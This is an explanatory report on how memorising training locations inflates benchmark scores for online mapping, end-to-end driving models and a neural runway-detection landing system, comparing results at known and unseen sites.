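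The gap has persisted as models improved. *MapLightning* (Zheng, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that scores 77.7 on the original nuScenes split and 35.3 on the near split. On Argoverse 2 the figures are 78.0 and 63.3. The paper's comparison with earlier models shows that leakage also distorts the differences between methods. MapTracker, which combines information from successive frames, leads MapTRv2 by 14.6 points on the original split but by only 0.8 on the near split. MapLightning leads MapTracker by 1.6 points on the original split and 7.8 on the near split. A developer who used the original scores to choose a method for new streets would have overvalued MapTracker and underestimated MapLightning's improvement over it.

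Scores at unseen sites also depend on which geographic split is used. MapLightning scores 45.8 on the split of Yuan and colleagues and 35.3 on the near split, although both keep nearly all test places out of training (2.1% and 0.9% of validation images overlap). The borders of a split determine how varied the training roads are and how hard the test roads are. Developers who quote a score for new places should name the split and preferably report scores on several.

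### The same scenes for both models

A car could drive well even with a poor online map. The evidence that memory of training places also affects driving comes from *Don't Test Where You Trained*, a study by researchers in Karlsruhe. It examines NAVSIMv1, the standard benchmark for end-to-end driving models, which go directly from sensor data to a planned path. Its scenes come from recorded drives in Las Vegas, Boston, Pittsburgh and Singapore. The model plans the next 4 seconds, and a simple simulation scores the plan from 0 to 100 for progress, comfort and distance from other vehicles. Leaving the road reduces the score to zero. In the original split, 89.6% of the test scenes lie within 4 metres of a training scene.

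The new geographic split reduces that share to 0.2%. The researchers assigned each region entirely to one set and made sure every set included all four cities and rare features such as roundabouts and hotel drop-off zones. Discarding the overlapping test scenes instead would have left very few to test on.

Comparing the two versions of each model on their own test sets would have been misleading, because the splits contain different mixes of cities. Las Vegas supplies a third of the original test scenes and more than half of the new ones, and the geographic training set has about 50% more scenes from Singapore, the only city where traffic drives on the left. On their own test sets, the three models with sensors scored 0.3 to 2.1 points lower under the geographic split and a model without sensors scored 2.3 points higher, which would make leakage seem to matter little. The researchers therefore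 also tested both versions of each model on the same 7,941 scenes, none of which either version had seen in training. Only the version trained on the original split could have seen those places on other drives.

DiffusionDrive uses cameras and lidar, while Latent TransFuser (LTF) and DrivoR use cameras only. Ego-MLP receives only the car's own motion and recent path, so it cannot recognise a place.

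| Model | Trained on original split | Trained on geographic split | Loss, all 7,941 scenes | Loss where a training drive had passed | Loss elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive | 87.45 | 81.39 | 6.1 | 6.9 | 0.7 |
| LTF | 81.02 | 77.19 | 3.8 | 5.0 | −2.8 |
| DrivoR | 93.16 | 89.72 | 3.4 | 4.0 | 0.3 |
| Ego-MLP | 64.34 | 62.82 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 0.8 |

Ego-MLP lost 1.5 points, which roughly indicates how much the different mix of training scenes matters by itself. The models with sensors lost 3.4 to 6.1 points.

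The last two columns of the table show where the loss occurred. The researchers counted a scene as visited if a training drive in the original split had passed within 5 metres of it in the same direction. DiffusionDrive lost 6.9 points on the 6,769 visited scenes when trained on the geographic split, and 0.7 points on the other 1,172, which could be due to chance. The loss was largest within 2 metres of a training drive and disappeared beyond 5 metres. If the geographic training set had simply been worse, scores should have fallen in both groups.

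The visited and unvisited scenes differ in other ways, which weakens the comparison somewhat. Nearly two thirds of the unvisited scenes are in Singapore, and only 41 are in Las Vegas. But all three models with sensors also lost more at visited places within each of Singapore, Boston and Pittsburgh, although the difference for DrivoR in Boston was too small to be conclusive. The only odd result is that LTF did better at unvisited places after geographic training, which gives it a negative loss. This result comes from about ten drives by one vehicle in Singapore, and the extra Singapore training data may explain it.

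The statistics are careful by the standards of the field. The researchers trained DiffusionDrive and LTF three times on each split and compared every pairing of each model's runs across the two splits. The gap was positive in all 18 comparisons. They calculated margins of error by resampling whole drives instead of single scenes. DrivoR and Ego-MLP had only one training run per split, so their figures are less certain. On a further 3,859 scenes from the validation sets of both splits, the gap was 8.7 points for DiffusionDrive and 4.8 for LTF.

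The original-split version of DiffusionDrive led the other version by about 7 points on scenes that only it had trained on, and by almost the same margin on new drives through places it had seen in training. For this model, a split that keeps training and test drives separate but lets them share places therefore gives much the same advantage as testing on the training data.

### Where the points go

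Most scenes at an unseen site went about as well as at a known one, but the share that scored zero roughly doubled. For DiffusionDrive, that share rose from 5.4% to 10.6%, while the average score over the remaining scenes fell by only 1.4 points. For DrivoR, it rose from 2.7% to 5.5%.

The size of the errors varies by model. Almost half of DiffusionDrive's drop in score came from plans that left the road by more than half a metre, and more than a fifth came from collisions on the road. About half of DrivoR's drop came from plans that left the road by less than half a metre. The score penalises leaving the road by a few decimetres as heavily as leaving it by much more, so part of DrivoR's drop reflects small errors at the kerb rather than gross errors about where the road is. On a narrow street in Pittsburgh, the geographic versions of DiffusionDrive and LTF planned a path a few decimetres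 too far to the left and scored zero, while the original versions scored 98.

The maps that DiffusionDrive and LTF draw as a side task help to explain the failures. About 65% of the map area is out of view of every camera or hidden behind something. Accuracy is the area that the predicted and true roads share, divided by the area that either covers, so 1 is a perfect match. The original version of DiffusionDrive scored 0.65 for hidden road and 0.66 for visible road. It scored slightly higher on hidden lane centre lines (0.35) than on visible ones (0.32). The geographic version scored 0.48 for hidden road and 0.54 for visible road.

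A model can predict some hidden parts of the road without remembering the place, because lanes tend to continue and the two sides of a street tend to match. Lilja and colleagues make the same point about one of their examples, a lane divider that a model drew correctly although no camera showed it. The 0.48 on the geographic version is a fair estimate of how well a model can do by such inference alone, and the rise to 0.65 is what memory of the place adds.

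The map labels might have caused the models to memorise places, because training a model to draw maps rewards it for storing them. The researchers tested this by retraining DiffusionDrive and LTF without the map task. The gap for DiffusionDrive was 5.6 points with the task and 5.5 without it. For LTF it grew from 3.5 to 5.8, mainly because the geographic version did worse without map training. DrivoR never had a map task and still showed a gap, so learning to imitate the human driver at a place is evidently enough to produce one.

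The models therefore stored some routes as well as layouts. At a wide Boston intersection without lane markings, all the nearby training drives had taken the same path across, and the original versions of DiffusionDrive and LTF followed it. Neither generated an alternative. This is useful while the usual route is open but could be hazardous when it is closed.

The Karlsruhe researchers also tested SparseDrive, an end-to-end model that produces an explicit map, on nuScenes with the near split of Lilja and colleagues. Its mapping score fell by 59%, from 55.1 to 22.3. Its average collision rate rose from 0.08% to 0.79%, and the average distance between its planned path and the human driver's rose from 0.61 to 0.76 metres. The tenfold rise in collisions is harder to interpret than the NAVSIMv1 figures because each version of SparseDrive was evaluated on a different test set, so some of the increase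 may come from harder streets.

SparseDrive's detection score also fell on the geographic split, from 0.418 to 0.328, or about a fifth. This is much smaller than the fall in mapping, which is consistent with the common assumption that overlap matters less for things that move than for kerbs and lane markings. Zheng and colleagues keep the original nuScenes split for detecting vehicles and pedestrians on those grounds. The drop suggests that overlap still affects detection, though here too the change of test scenes may be partly responsible. The mapping result is the closer parallel for a runway detector, because runways don't move.

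### Inflation or a real gain

If a developer claims that a model can drive on new streets, the 3.4 to 6.1 points are inflation, and the geographic split gives the fairer estimate. For a service that will only ever use the streets it trained on, such as a shuttle on a fixed route, the original split is closer to the real situation because it tests on separate drives past mostly familiar places. Withholding the shuttle's streets from training would roughly double the share of scenes in which DiffusionDrive fails completely, to gain an ability the operator does not need.

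The NAVSIMv1 results even give some support to benign specialisation. At unvisited places, DiffusionDrive did as well when trained on the original split as when trained on the geographic split, so memorising some streets had not made it worse at driving on others. The version trained on the original split also kept its advantage on separate drives through the visited streets, with different traffic and at a different time, so its memory does not depend on matching one set of images.

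But even the better versions fail too often for use in any service. When tested mostly at known places, DrivoR still scored zero in 2.7% of the scenes, or about one 4-second plan in 37. The benchmark selects difficult scenes, so this is not a failure rate per kilometre driven, but it shows that remembering the streets does not make up for weaknesses in the rest of the driving task.

The benchmarks also do not show whether the advantage survives a change in the street. Nobody sorted the scenes by the time between the training drives and the test drive, or looked for places where the road had changed in between. *Don't Test Where You Trained* reports that at some places the reference map lacked a stretch of drivable road that the cameras appeared to show. The geographic versions of the models drew the road, while the original versions left it out, as the labels at that place had taught them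 to. Lilja and colleagues describe a similar case, in which a model trained on the near split drew lane dividers that were visible in the images but missing from the reference map. In both cases the score penalised the model that relied on the camera images. If the reference map were out of date instead of incomplete, a model that reproduced the labels it had learned for a place would lead a car to plan for a road that no longer exists.

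Two more tests would help considerably in deciding whether the memory is benign. In the simpler one, researchers would use existing data, grouping the test scenes at visited places by the number of days since the last training drive there and plotting the advantage over the geographic version against that number. A flat line over a year or more would suggest that the memory tolerates ordinary wear, changing seasons and new shop fronts. A steady decline would show how often the model needs retraining.

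The other test needs streets that have changed, for example where workers have moved a kerb, repainted lanes or closed a turn. Researchers would record drives after the change and test two models, one trained on the old street and one that has never seen it. If the model trained on the old street does at least as well, it can follow the camera images when they conflict with the layout it memorised, and the operator loses nothing by training on its own route. If it does worse, it is relying on the old layout despite the camera images. The comparison with the second model is needed because a drop in the first model's score could simply mean that the new layout is harder to drive.

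For a safety argument, the relevant figure is the score at the changed places alone, because an average over all streets can hide failures there. Suppose a model trained on the route keeps its 6.9-point advantage wherever nothing has changed, but scores 30 points below the other model wherever something has. Its average stays ahead until about 19% of the places have changed. Long before that, every vehicle in the fleet would be making the same mistake at the same altered junction several times a day.

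### What a four-second scene leaves out

Both interpretations rest on short recorded scenes, which omit much of what makes driving difficult. In NAVSIMv1 the model plans once, and the other road users then repeat their recorded movements whatever the model's car does. A pedestrian cannot step back, and a driver cannot brake to let the car in. The benchmark therefore cannot show whether familiarity with a street helps or hurts a model in dealing with the people on it.

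Each scene also starts from a state that a human driver produced. Löwens, Funke and Condurache (2026), in *Driving on Memory*, point out that the car's initial speed and acceleration can reveal the manoeuvre. If the human had begun to brake for a red light, the car is already braking when the model takes over, and the model only needs to keep braking. A good plan at a traffic light is therefore weak evidence that the model detected the light.

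A recorded start also keeps the car where the training drives went. In service, each steering error shifts the car's starting position for the next second, so after several small errors the car may be at an angle and a distance from the kerb that no training drive covered. A stored path might then pull the car back to the usual line, or it might no longer fit the view from the cameras. Recorded scenes cannot show which would happen, because errors do not accumulate in them.

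Some newer benchmarks move the car off the recorded path by rendering artificial camera views from nearby positions. *Don't Test Where You Trained* leaves open whether location memorisation affects scores on these benchmarks, and the evidence so far is mixed. Löwens and colleagues trained DrivoR without Pittsburgh and found no drop on a benchmark that includes rendered views. The Karlsruhe researchers withheld the same city from DiffusionDrive and LTF and found a large drop on recorded scenes.

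## How far a driving model gets on knowledge of the place alone

A driving model can do well on a familiar street because it has prior information about the road or because it responds to the traffic, and a benchmark score does not distinguish the two. In August 2026, Löwens and colleagues at Bosch separated them by removing the cameras. Their model plans from data recorded on earlier drives at the same spot, so it has information about the street's layout but not about who is on it now.

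### A planner that cannot see the street

The starting point was DrivoR, a driving model that normally works from cameras. An image encoder condenses the camera images into 64 tokens, which are lists of numbers that summarise the scene. A planner takes these tokens, the car's speed and acceleration, and a command such as "turn left". It then proposes 64 paths, scores each one and picks the best.

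Löwens and colleagues kept the planner but replaced its input tokens. They ran the encoder over the benchmark's training images and stored the resulting tokens with the car's position and heading at each image. In a test scene, the modified model, MemoryDrivoR, fetches up to ten stored frames from within 20 metres of the car, at most one from each earlier drive. A small network compresses each frame's 64 tokens to 8, taking into account the frame's position relative to the car. The planner, which they briefly retrained on this kind of input, then works as before but without any image of the test scene.

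The stored frames contain traffic, but most come from drives several weeks before or after the test drive, so they don't show the traffic present during the test. Compression also removes some of the traffic information. A separate network trained to find vehicles and people in the tokens scored 10.9 out of 100 for accuracy before compression and 7.9 after. For lanes, crossings and other fixed features, accuracy barely changed, from 49.7 to 49.1.

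The table compares MemoryDrivoR with the ordinary camera version and with a version that has no cameras or memory and receives only the car's motion and the command. In a closed-loop test, the model plans repeatedly, and each plan changes what it encounters next. All scores run from 0 to 100, but scores from different benchmarks are not comparable.

| Test | Cameras | Memory only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
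| NAVSIMv1: one 4-second plan from a recorded scene | 93.7 | 91.1 | 72.9 |
| NAVSIMv2: a second plan from rendered views | 46.7 | 45.0 | 28.3 |
| HUGSIM: closed loop in reconstructed streets | 36.4 | 32.2 | 29.1 |
| Bench2Drive: closed loop in a game-engine simulator | 61.0 | 34.7 | 11.6 |
| RealEngine: one plan | 86.6 | 87.1 | 65.6 |
| RealEngine: closed loop | 88.2 | 72.3 | 55.1 |
| RealEngine: closed loop with inserted hazardous road users | 53.8 | 28.1 | 39.2 |

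On NAVSIMv1, the camera version scores 20.8 points higher than the version with neither cameras nor memory, and memory recovers 18.2 of those points. With memory, MemoryDrivoR also scores higher than DiffusionDrive, which gets 88.0 with cameras and lidar. It scores 89.8 with only a single stored frame.

### Why short tests flatter the memory model

Part of the explanation lies in the scoring formula, which the benchmark's designers set out in *NAVSIM* (2024):

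score = penalties × (5 × progress + 5 × safety margin + 2 × comfort) / 12

The penalty factor, and with it the score, drops to 0 if the car causes a collision with another road user or leaves the road. Covering 10% less distance lowers the score by only about 4 points, so a planner that cannot see the traffic should drive slowly wherever traffic is usually dense. MemoryDrivoR does this, and it scored 86.0 for progress against 90.0 for the camera version. That difference accounts for roughly 1.7 of the 2.6 points by which its overall score is lower. A slow car meets few other road users in 4 seconds, and the two versions avoided at-fault collisions almost equally often (98.3 against 99.0).

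The car's own motion supplies much of the remaining information, because some scenes begin with the car already braking. Löwens and colleagues found that the car was already braking in most of the cases they examined where MemoryDrivoR stopped at a red light or a crossing. The stored frames showed where the crossing was, and the deceleration indicated that the car should stop there.

The RealEngine results support this account because they include the same kind of scene with and without the hint from the recorded speed. When the models planned only once, the memory version did as well as the camera version. In closed loop, the recorded speed is available only for the first plan, and after that the speed depends on the model's own driving. There the memory version fell from 87.1 to 72.3, while the camera version held steady. However, RealEngine has only 14 such scenes, and drifting off the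 recorded path may explain some of the fall.

NAVSIM tries to exclude easy points by removing scenes in which a car that holds its speed and heading scores above 80, which lowers this baseline's average from 79 to 22. The filter catches scenes a model could solve from the car's motion alone, but it lets through scenes a model could solve by combining motion with a memory of the road. The NAVSIM paper also warns that a high score does not guarantee good closed-loop driving and urges researchers to use interactive simulators as well.

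Bench2Drive helps the memory model much less, because every scenario starts with the car standing still and the routes are far longer than 4 seconds. MemoryDrivoR completed 21 of 220 routes without an infraction, including all five of the type in which another car merges onto a motorway and slowing down before the merge is always enough. On routes with pedestrians and cyclists it scored 28.2, against 64.5 with cameras. The comparison is imperfect because the researchers had to make the memory version choose its paths by progress alone. Without that change it often never drove off, and it scored 26.6.

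Long episodes are not enough to make a driving benchmark demanding. HUGSIM episodes last up to 56 seconds, but a model driving from memory of the place came within 4.2 points of one using cameras, probably because the 87 scenarios derive from only 12 mostly straight routes. A demanding benchmark also needs road users who force the car to respond.

### Knowing the road and reacting to traffic

These results make it possible to distinguish static from dynamic information. Static information stays the same from one visit to the next. It includes lanes, kerbs and crossings, and arguably a site's usual traffic patterns, such as where queues form. Dynamic information describes the current scene, such as a pedestrian, the colour of the light or a van blocking the lane.

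The safety tests in *RealEngine* (Jiang, Song and colleagues, 2025) concern dynamic information. They rebuild a street from recorded sensor data and insert 3D models of vehicles that change lane suddenly or block a junction. The simulator renders new camera images after each move, so the hazard is visible to a model with cameras. All versions did worse in these tests, but MemoryDrivoR scored 28.1, below even the version with neither cameras nor memory, which scored 39.2. A plausible reason is that a planner with a memory of where the road leads makes good progress along it even when an obstacle is in the way. There were only 21 tests, so the order could be due to chance, although MemoryDrivoR also scored lower (43.4 against 51.9) in 28 tests in which two copies of the model shared the road.

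Site-specific training mainly improves a model's knowledge of a site's fixed features, so a combined score can rise while the model's reaction to traffic gets no better. DrivoR lost 3.4 points on NAVSIMv1 when researchers withheld the test places from its training, and 2.6 when it could not see the current scene but kept a memory of the place. The test scenes differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that a developer could gain at least as much on this benchmark by letting a model memorise streets as by letting it see the traffic. For a shuttle on a fixed route, memorised streets would be a poor substitute for seeing traffic, so the operator should test the two abilities separately.

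An operator can test whether a system has learned the road by running it in closed loop, in light traffic, through the junctions on its route. This test is worth running because leading models that turn correctly on NAVSIM failed turns in *LaWanle* (2026), a benchmark of 269 turns from three closed-loop simulators. They usually failed by leaving the road or hitting a fixed object, and only about a tenth of the failures were collisions with other vehicles.

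To test whether a model reacts to other road users, developers can insert road users, as in RealEngine, or hide the ones already in a recording. *Auto-JEPA* (2026) blanked out all road users in 15,364 scenes, which changed the model's internal representation of its plan about three times as much as blanking out equal areas at random. This check is easy to run and shows that the model uses information about other road users. It cannot show that the model uses the information correctly, so insertion tests are still needed.

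An aircraft landing system could likewise locate all twelve of its runways perfectly and still miss a maintenance vehicle parked on one of them.

### The dispute over Pittsburgh

Löwens and colleagues also asked whether ordinary camera models score well because they have memorised the test locations. They trained the camera version of DrivoR without scenes from Pittsburgh and tested it only on Pittsburgh scenes in NAVSIMv2. It scored 42.7, compared with 39.0 for the version trained on all four cities. Withholding two simulated towns in Bench2Drive barely changed the score (61.2 against 61.0). Löwens and colleagues concluded that memorising locations is unlikely to be the main reason these models score well.

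*Don't Test Where You Trained* removed Pittsburgh from the training data of DiffusionDrive and LTF and tested both models on the recorded scenes of NAVSIMv1. On Pittsburgh scenes, DiffusionDrive's score fell from 85.8 to 75.0 and LTF's from 79.4 to 68.8, while both lost less than one point in the other cities. Ego-MLP, which has no sensor input and so cannot recognise a place, lost 3.3 points. Some of the drop therefore comes from having seen less of how people drive in Pittsburgh, but about 7 points of it remain for the two models with sensors.

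*Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2025) explains how NAVSIMv2 scores a driving model. The model first plans from a recorded scene. It then plans again from artificial images that show the street from positions near where the human driver was 4 seconds later, up to 2 metres to either side. The final score is the product of the scores from the two stages. If the artificial images disturb the cues that a model has memorised, its memory might bring no advantage in the second stage.

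But the first stage uses recorded scenes, and the Karlsruhe researchers tested their models on those same scenes. On the 174 from Pittsburgh, DiffusionDrive fell from 68.3 to 48.9 and LTF from 62.3 to 46.4. If DrivoR's first-stage score had fallen in the same proportion, its second-stage score would have had to rise by about half to produce a total of 42.7, which is hard to believe of a model that has lost part of its training data.

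DrivoR may memorise less than the other two models, but the geographic split only partly supports this. DrivoR evidently remembered parts of Pittsburgh, since it lost 9.1 points on recorded scenes at places there that a training drive had passed. DiffusionDrive lost 16.1 points at those places and LTF lost 7.7.

The scoring method and chance may explain most of what is left. NAVSIMv2 multiplies the scores from its two stages, so a 9-point loss in the first stage would lower a total of 39 by only 4 or 5 points. Löwens and colleagues give one score per training set and no margin of error, and scores can vary widely between training runs. LTF's loss in Pittsburgh on NAVSIMv1 ranged from 5.4 to 14.8 points depending on which pair of runs the Karlsruhe researchers compared. Chance could hide a loss of 4 or 5 points if the run with all the cities scored unusually low and the run without Pittsburgh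 scored unusually high.

Other differences help a model that doesn't know the place. Cao and colleagues discard starting positions that would already break a rule, so a car that left the road in the first stage starts the second stage back on it. They also give more weight to the rendered views closest to where the first plan ended, so two versions that plan different distances are scored mostly on different views.

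The training sets do not match either. Löwens and colleagues report keeping about 80% of the training data, but by the Karlsruhe group's counts, Pittsburgh supplies only about a tenth of the scenes available for training. Neither group explains the discrepancy.

The Karlsruhe result is the stronger evidence for recorded scenes because it comes from repeated runs and agrees with the experiment on the geographic split. It is compatible with the Bosch conclusion, which concerns the main source of the scores. A DrivoR that had never seen the test places still scored 89.7 on recorded scenes, so it must have got most of its knowledge of the road from the cameras. It is still unclear whether memorised places help on rendered views. Löwens and colleagues could narrow the question without further training by publishing the scores for the two stages separately, since they needed both to compute the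 product.

### Site knowledge in a file and in the weights

MemoryDrivoR stores its knowledge of places in a 6.3-gigabyte file covering four cities, whereas DiffusionDrive and LTF store theirs in the same weights they use to recognise pedestrians. For a system confined to known sites, where this knowledge is stored may matter more than how much of it there is.

Each entry in the file has a position, and the operator can record its date. Engineers can therefore list the streets the file covers, delete the entries for a rebuilt junction and add new ones without changing anything else. They can also switch the file off to measure what it contributes.

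Finding out what a model's weights store requires an experiment. Researchers either retrain the model without a place, as in the Pittsburgh tests, or compare its errors near and far from training places, as Hubbertz and colleagues did for mapping models. The second method gives one number for the whole model and does not identify which streets it has memorised. Checking a model's outputs can also miss what it has learned about a place. The Karlsruhe researchers found that, on one road in Las Vegas, models trained on drives there followed a slight bend that neither the lane markings on the map nor the camera images indicated. Versions not trained on that road drew similar maps but went straight on and hit a vehicle, so checking the predicted maps would not have revealed that the first models had learned the bend.

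The file is not fully transparent, because its tokens are numbers that people cannot read. A surveyed map is easier to check, since every lane is a line with coordinates. But when Löwens and colleagues gave the planner such a map instead of stored frames, it scored 86.6 on NAVSIMv1, 4.5 points lower than with the frames. They suggest that the frames also convey how crowded a place usually is.

Storing knowledge of a place in a separate file also lets engineers test what happens when that knowledge is wrong. *PriorEye* (Yeon, Ramtoula and De Martini, 2026) gave driving models a store of encoded street photographs, taken every 5 metres and covering about 6.5 square kilometres in under a gigabyte. The model retrieves the photographs for roughly the next 100 metres of its route. On the hard scenes of NAVSIMv2, a planner scored 47.9 with this store and 44.9 without it. Replacing the photographs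 with ones from 500 metres away lowered the score to 38.5, worse than having no store.

Yeon and colleagues then added a fallback, a small set of learned tokens that do not depend on the place and that the model can use when the photographs do not seem to fit. With this fallback, the model scored 48.6 when given the right photographs and 45.3 when given the wrong ones. This is encouraging, but a photograph from another street is an easy mismatch to detect. A photograph of the right street taken before a kerb moved would be a harder test, and they have not yet built a way to update the store or remove old entries.

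The store also helped when the cameras failed. With heavy simulated mud on the lenses, the planner lost 32.5% of its score with the store and 53.2% without it. The Bosch results are a reason to treat this gain with caution, because a car with muddy cameras may keep to its lane from memory and score well while it cannot see a cyclist. A safe system should probably slow down or stop instead.

A model that stores knowledge of a place outside its weights depends on positioning to retrieve it. When Löwens and colleagues simulated errors typical of consumer-grade positioning, MemoryDrivoR's score fell from 91.1 to 86.9. With larger errors it fell to 78.5, not far above the 72.9 of the version with no memory. A model that stores the knowledge in its weights avoids this problem because it recognises the place from the images. However, it has no retrieval step for engineers to monitor, so they cannot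 easily tell when it is relying on memory.

For a fixed route, one could train the model on many other places, so that it has to learn to interpret roads, and store knowledge of the route in a file. Neither team reports testing this. When Löwens and colleagues gave DrivoR both cameras and memory, its score stayed at 93.7 on NAVSIMv1 and rose from 61.0 to 63.2 on Bench2Drive, but the memory held only places the model had seen in training. A better experiment would withhold the route from training, put it in the file, and measure how many of the 3.4 to 6.1 points lost under the geographic split the model regains. If it regains most of them, the operator could keep the benefit of knowing the route in a form that engineers can date and correct.

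## Runway detection on trained and untrained runways

Runways are better than streets for comparing known and unseen sites. Aviation authorities standardise their markings, and open data list the coordinates of the runways at every airport in the world. Bougacha and colleagues counted close to 980 runways at 260 of the busiest airports. A determined developer could collect images of all of them, which nobody could do for streets.

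*Neural Network Based Runway Landing Guidance for General Aviation Autoland* (Balduzzi, Ferrari Bravo and colleagues, 2021) is a detailed public account of Daedalean's landing system for small aircraft. It describes the system, its data and a day of test flights in Florida. Daedalean's engineers had spent a year studying the system with the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The networks are small by current standards, but the study compared their errors on runways they had been trained on with their errors on new ones, and the test flights included both kinds of runway.

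### From an image to a position

Daedalean's camera takes six 12-megapixel images a second. A neural network draws a box around each runway in view, and conventional software tracks the boxes between images. Once the pilot or the flight plan selects a runway, the system crops the image to an area three times the size of the box, resizes the crop to 128 by 128 pixels and passes it to another network, which measures the runway's shape. A formula converts these measurements into the aircraft's position, and a filter smooths the result by comparing it with how an aircraft normally descends.

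Balduzzi and colleagues' network estimates six quantities that describe the runway's outline instead of relying on its corners, because trees can hide corners and a small error in one can shift the estimated height a lot. Two of the quantities are the coordinates of the vanishing point, where the runway's edges would meet if they continued into the distance. Three are angles, including the one between the edges, and the last gives the position of the threshold, the near end of the runway. The display draws the resulting outline over the camera image. If the outline fits the runway and the stored runway width is correct, the calculated position is also correct.

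The system needs the width because a single camera cannot distinguish a narrow runway nearby from a wide one far away. The relation is:

distance = f × true width / width in the image

Here f is a constant of the camera, and both widths refer to the same part of the runway. If the database gives 30 metres for a runway that is 32 metres wide, the calculated distance and height are both about 6% too small. The angle of descent stays almost correct because it depends on the ratio of height to distance.

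The database holds the name, coordinates, width and slope of every runway that the system supports. Daedalean calls a runway "untrained" if the network was not trained on images of it. The database still lists the location and dimensions of these runways, so the tests measured how well the system recognises a listed runway. The system would give no guidance for a runway missing from the database.

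### Errors at known and unseen runways

Balduzzi and colleagues collected more than 200,000 images during approaches at 14 airports in Europe and the United States. People marked the runway in every image, which took about 20 seconds per image, or over 1,100 hours in total. The team added 30,000 synthetic images and trained on about 85% of the combined set.

The remaining images were divided into sets of about 2,000. One contained random images from the same approaches as the training data, some taken a fraction of a second before or after a training image. Three contained whole approaches to runways at Buochs in Switzerland, Brno in the Czech Republic and Valkaria in Florida, which the network had seen in training on other approaches. Another contained approaches to runways that were absent from training.

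The table gives the median error in three of the six quantities. The last column shows how often the true vertical position of the vanishing point fell within one standard deviation of the network's estimate, using the standard deviation the network predicted. If those predicted standard deviations are accurate, the figure should be about 68%.

| Images | Vanishing point, vertical (pixels) | Threshold (pixels) | Angle between edges (degrees) | Within the reported margin |
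|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random images, known runways | 1.6 | 1.6 | 0.4 | 73% |
| New approaches, Buochs | 1.0 | 1.1 | 0.5 | 81% |
| New approaches, Valkaria | 1.3 | 1.8 | 0.4 | 54% |
| New approaches, Brno | 6.2 | 5.8 | 0.9 | 23% |
| Unseen runways | 16.8 | 17.3 | 1.7 | 23% |

The vertical error at unseen runways was about ten times as large as on random images of known runways. The reported margins did not widen enough to match, so a pilot or monitor relying on them would have had little warning. Balduzzi and colleagues concluded that the model had "memorized some aspects of the runways in the training set". They proposed collecting data at more runways, simplifying the network or altering the training images more aggressively.

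The network had trained on other approaches at Brno, yet its vertical error there was about four times the error on random images, and its margins were as misleading as at the unseen runways. Balduzzi and colleagues do not explain why. An operator using Brno could not rely on the good results at Buochs and Valkaria, even though the network had trained on all three sites.

The engineers also computed these figures partway through development, after 275 rounds of training, although they usually allowed up to 1,000. Their later plots still show a wider spread of errors at the unseen runways and a consistent offset, so the weakness did not disappear with more training. However, the set of unseen runways is small. Its 2,000 images are about as many as four approaches produce.

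The horizon may partly explain the vertical offset the engineers found. The vanishing point of a level runway lies on the true horizon, so a network can estimate the point's height in the image from the skyline. Hills around an airport raise the skyline above the true horizon. A network that has learned the right correction for its training airports would apply the wrong one elsewhere, which would produce a similar offset. The engineers found that the network uses the horizon, but they did not test this explanation.

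That finding came from blurring parts of the image and measuring how far the estimated position moved. Blurring a small patch had the most effect on the runway's corners and edges and along the horizon. Blurring the whole runway nearly always had more effect than blurring everything else, which suggests that the network relies mainly on the runway and not on nearby objects such as hangars. At Buochs, however, the network relied less on the corners and more on the surroundings as the aircraft came close.

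The test covered one approach each at Brno, Buochs and Valkaria, all runways in the network's training data, so it does not explain the errors at untrained runways. It also cannot rule out memorisation, because a network can use only the runway part of the image and still rely on details it learned from that particular runway. Repeating the test at an untrained runway would show whether the network uses different features there or uses the same ones and still makes errors.

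### Eighteen approaches in Florida

On 31 March 2021 a Cessna 182 with a camera under its right wing made two test flights along Florida's Atlantic coast with FAA observers aboard. Daedalean had already collected training images there on 25 approaches to runway 10 at Sebastian and two to runway 23 at the same airport. It had made no training approaches to Vero Beach. The detection system's weights did not change during the test flights, so it could not improve by returning to a runway.

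| Runway | Training approaches | Test approaches | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sebastian 10 | 25 | 4 | Guidance on all, with brief losses of the runway during hard turns |
| Sebastian 23 | 2 | 7, as darkness fell | Guidance on all, starting closer in as the light faded |
| Vero Beach 12L | 0 | 4 | Guidance on two, none on the other two |
| Vero Beach 12R | 0 | 3, some into severe glare | Guidance on all |

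The system produced guidance on all 11 test approaches to known runways and on five of the seven to unseen ones. Both failures occurred at Vero Beach, where a runway parallel to the target came into view first. The system detected several runways, never settled on the right one, and gave no guidance because its estimated uncertainty was very high. If training had made no difference, there would still have been about a one in seven chance of both failures falling among the approaches to unseen runways.

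The system failed when choosing between runways, though it may have recognised both well enough. Balduzzi and colleagues intended a production version to show the pilot every runway it found and have the pilot choose one. Training on Vero Beach might not have solved the problem, but testing there before the system entered service would have revealed it.

Light also affected detection on trained runways. After the second flight, the aircraft returned to Melbourne, where Daedalean had made four training approaches, and the system did not find the runway at dusk. The landing was well outside the system's stated conditions, which require the sun to be at least 5 degrees above the horizon. FAA pilots also reported that in the evening they could see a runway that the system did not detect.

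Guidance at the unseen runways appeared accurate during the flights. On one approach to Vero Beach 12R, the system slightly underestimated its distance and height because the database had the wrong runway width. The angle of descent still stayed within 0.3 degrees of the satellite-navigation track, or about 10 metres of height two kilometres away. The track could be wrong by a similar amount, so the flights could not reveal small errors.

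The flights look better than the errors in the table partly because the measurement was coarse, and partly because Vero Beach lies on the same flat coast as Sebastian and Melbourne, so the skyline and vegetation were familiar although the runway was not. The driving researchers would call this near extrapolation. Both Vero Beach runways belong to a single airport, so even if every approach there had succeeded, failure at up to 95% of airports would still have been possible under the formula for flawless sites.

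Public accounts left out most of these findings. Daedalean's article in Future Transport News reported that the visual landing system (VLS) had spotted the untrained runway from almost 5 kilometres away, and concluded that "VLS won" in the sharp rolls. It did not mention the brief losses of the runway or the two approaches without guidance. A summary published by AVweb (2022) said the system successfully identified both trained and untrained runways. If identifying a runway means picking out the one on which the pilot intends to land, the system failed to do so on two of the seven approaches to untrained runways.

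### A guarantee without the worst runway

Balduzzi and colleagues also worked out what a formal performance guarantee for the runway-measuring network would look like. They divided each error by the uncertainty the network estimated for it. If these estimates were perfect, the normalised errors would follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The researchers aimed to bound how far the true mean and standard deviation could be from the measured ones.

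For the mean, the margin is:

margin = z × σ / √n

Here n is the number of independent test images and σ is the spread of the normalised errors, which the engineers cautiously assumed to be at most 5. They wanted at most a one-in-ten-million chance of the bounds failing across all six quantities, which makes z about 5.8. With a million images, the margin is 0.029. The measured mean for the vertical position of the vanishing point was 0.088, so the true mean would lie between 0.059 and 0.117.

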